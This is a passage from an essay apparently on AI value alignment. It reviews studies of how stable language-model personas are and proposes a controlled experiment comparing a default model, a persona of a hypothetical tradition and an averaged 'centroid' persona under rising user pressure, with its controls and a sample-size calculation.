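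*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave models characters based on World Values Survey profiles and had them hold repeated conversations. It compared each character's values in its first two conversations with its values overall, and by the strictest measure only 1.9% of GPT-4o's characters changed. But many characters with moderate profiles ended up closer to the traditional and survival ends of the survey's scales than their profiles specified. Models therefore do not always drift towards moderate positions, although the *VALUEFLOW* result might suggest that they do. The conversations included no systematic attempt to change the characters' minds.

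### An experiment nobody has run

No published study seems to have compared a model's default answers with those it gives in a consistently held traditional persona under the same pressure. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) comes close, because it had models debate moral dilemmas in assigned personas, but it aimed to measure how personas affect judgment and persuasion. The missing comparison would be fairly cheap to run.

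A model's default answers lean towards American values and would be a poor stand-in for a composite, so the experiment also needs an explicit one. Suppose that Hill is a real tradition whose members have checked the researchers' description of it. The researchers would then run the same model with five sets of instructions.

| Version | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Default | Answer as usual |
| Hill, answers only | Hill's answers to 50 value questions |
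| Hill, with reasons | The same answers, with the stories, precedents and arguments behind them |
| Centroid, answers only | The average of many communities' answers to the 50 questions |
| Centroid, with reasons | The same averages, with the best reasons that skilled writers can find for them |

Comparing Hill with the centroid would show whether it matters that a community holds the values. Comparing answers alone with answers plus reasons would test MacIntyre's claim that reasons help a tradition cope with new cases. If the centroid did well only with reasons, that would support Stout's view that people can build a sound moral language from borrowed parts.

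All five versions would need instructions of the same length, with the same request to keep to their views. Otherwise, a persona might hold firm only because of a request that the default never received. The same persuader should ask each version the same questions in the same order, and argue for a position equally far from each version's starting answer, because a score of 9 has more room to fall than a score of 6.

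The pressure would rise in steps. The researchers would first reword the questions to measure how often answers change for no reason, and would subtract this rate from the later results. Then the user would name a country, insist five times without giving a reason, and offer ten rounds of bad arguments followed by ten rounds of good ones. Finally, the researchers would give each version dilemmas written after the model's training ended. Members of Hill could judge, without knowing which version produced each answer, whether Hill's changed answers were sensible developments of the tradition or departures from it.

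Counting reversals alone would not distinguish stubbornness from judgment. Suppose the Hill persona reversed 10% of its answers after plain insistence and 40% after good arguments, while the centroid reversed 40% after each. The two would look equally open to argument, but only the Hill persona would be distinguishing good arguments from insistence. That result would favour the tradition, and the opposite result would favour the composite. If the default did better than both, the most likely explanation would be its training, which neither set of instructions could match.

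The researchers should also ask about connected claims, such as those about duty, scope and spouse, before and after the pressure. A version that gave up the duty claim but still said that children must accept their parents' choice because they owe obedience would have kept most of its answers but become incoherent.

Sixty dilemmas would be too few. Each version would need about 330 separate dilemmas to give the test 80% power to detect a difference between reversal rates of 25% and 35% at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same dilemmas for every version would reduce the number somewhat, but repeating a few dilemmas many times would not help much.

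The experiment would still test only a description of Hill, not the tradition. For comparison, members could go through the same scripts, with their consent and an explanation afterwards. If the persona gave in where they held firm, or held firm where they changed their minds, its results would be weak evidence of how a living tradition responds to pressure.
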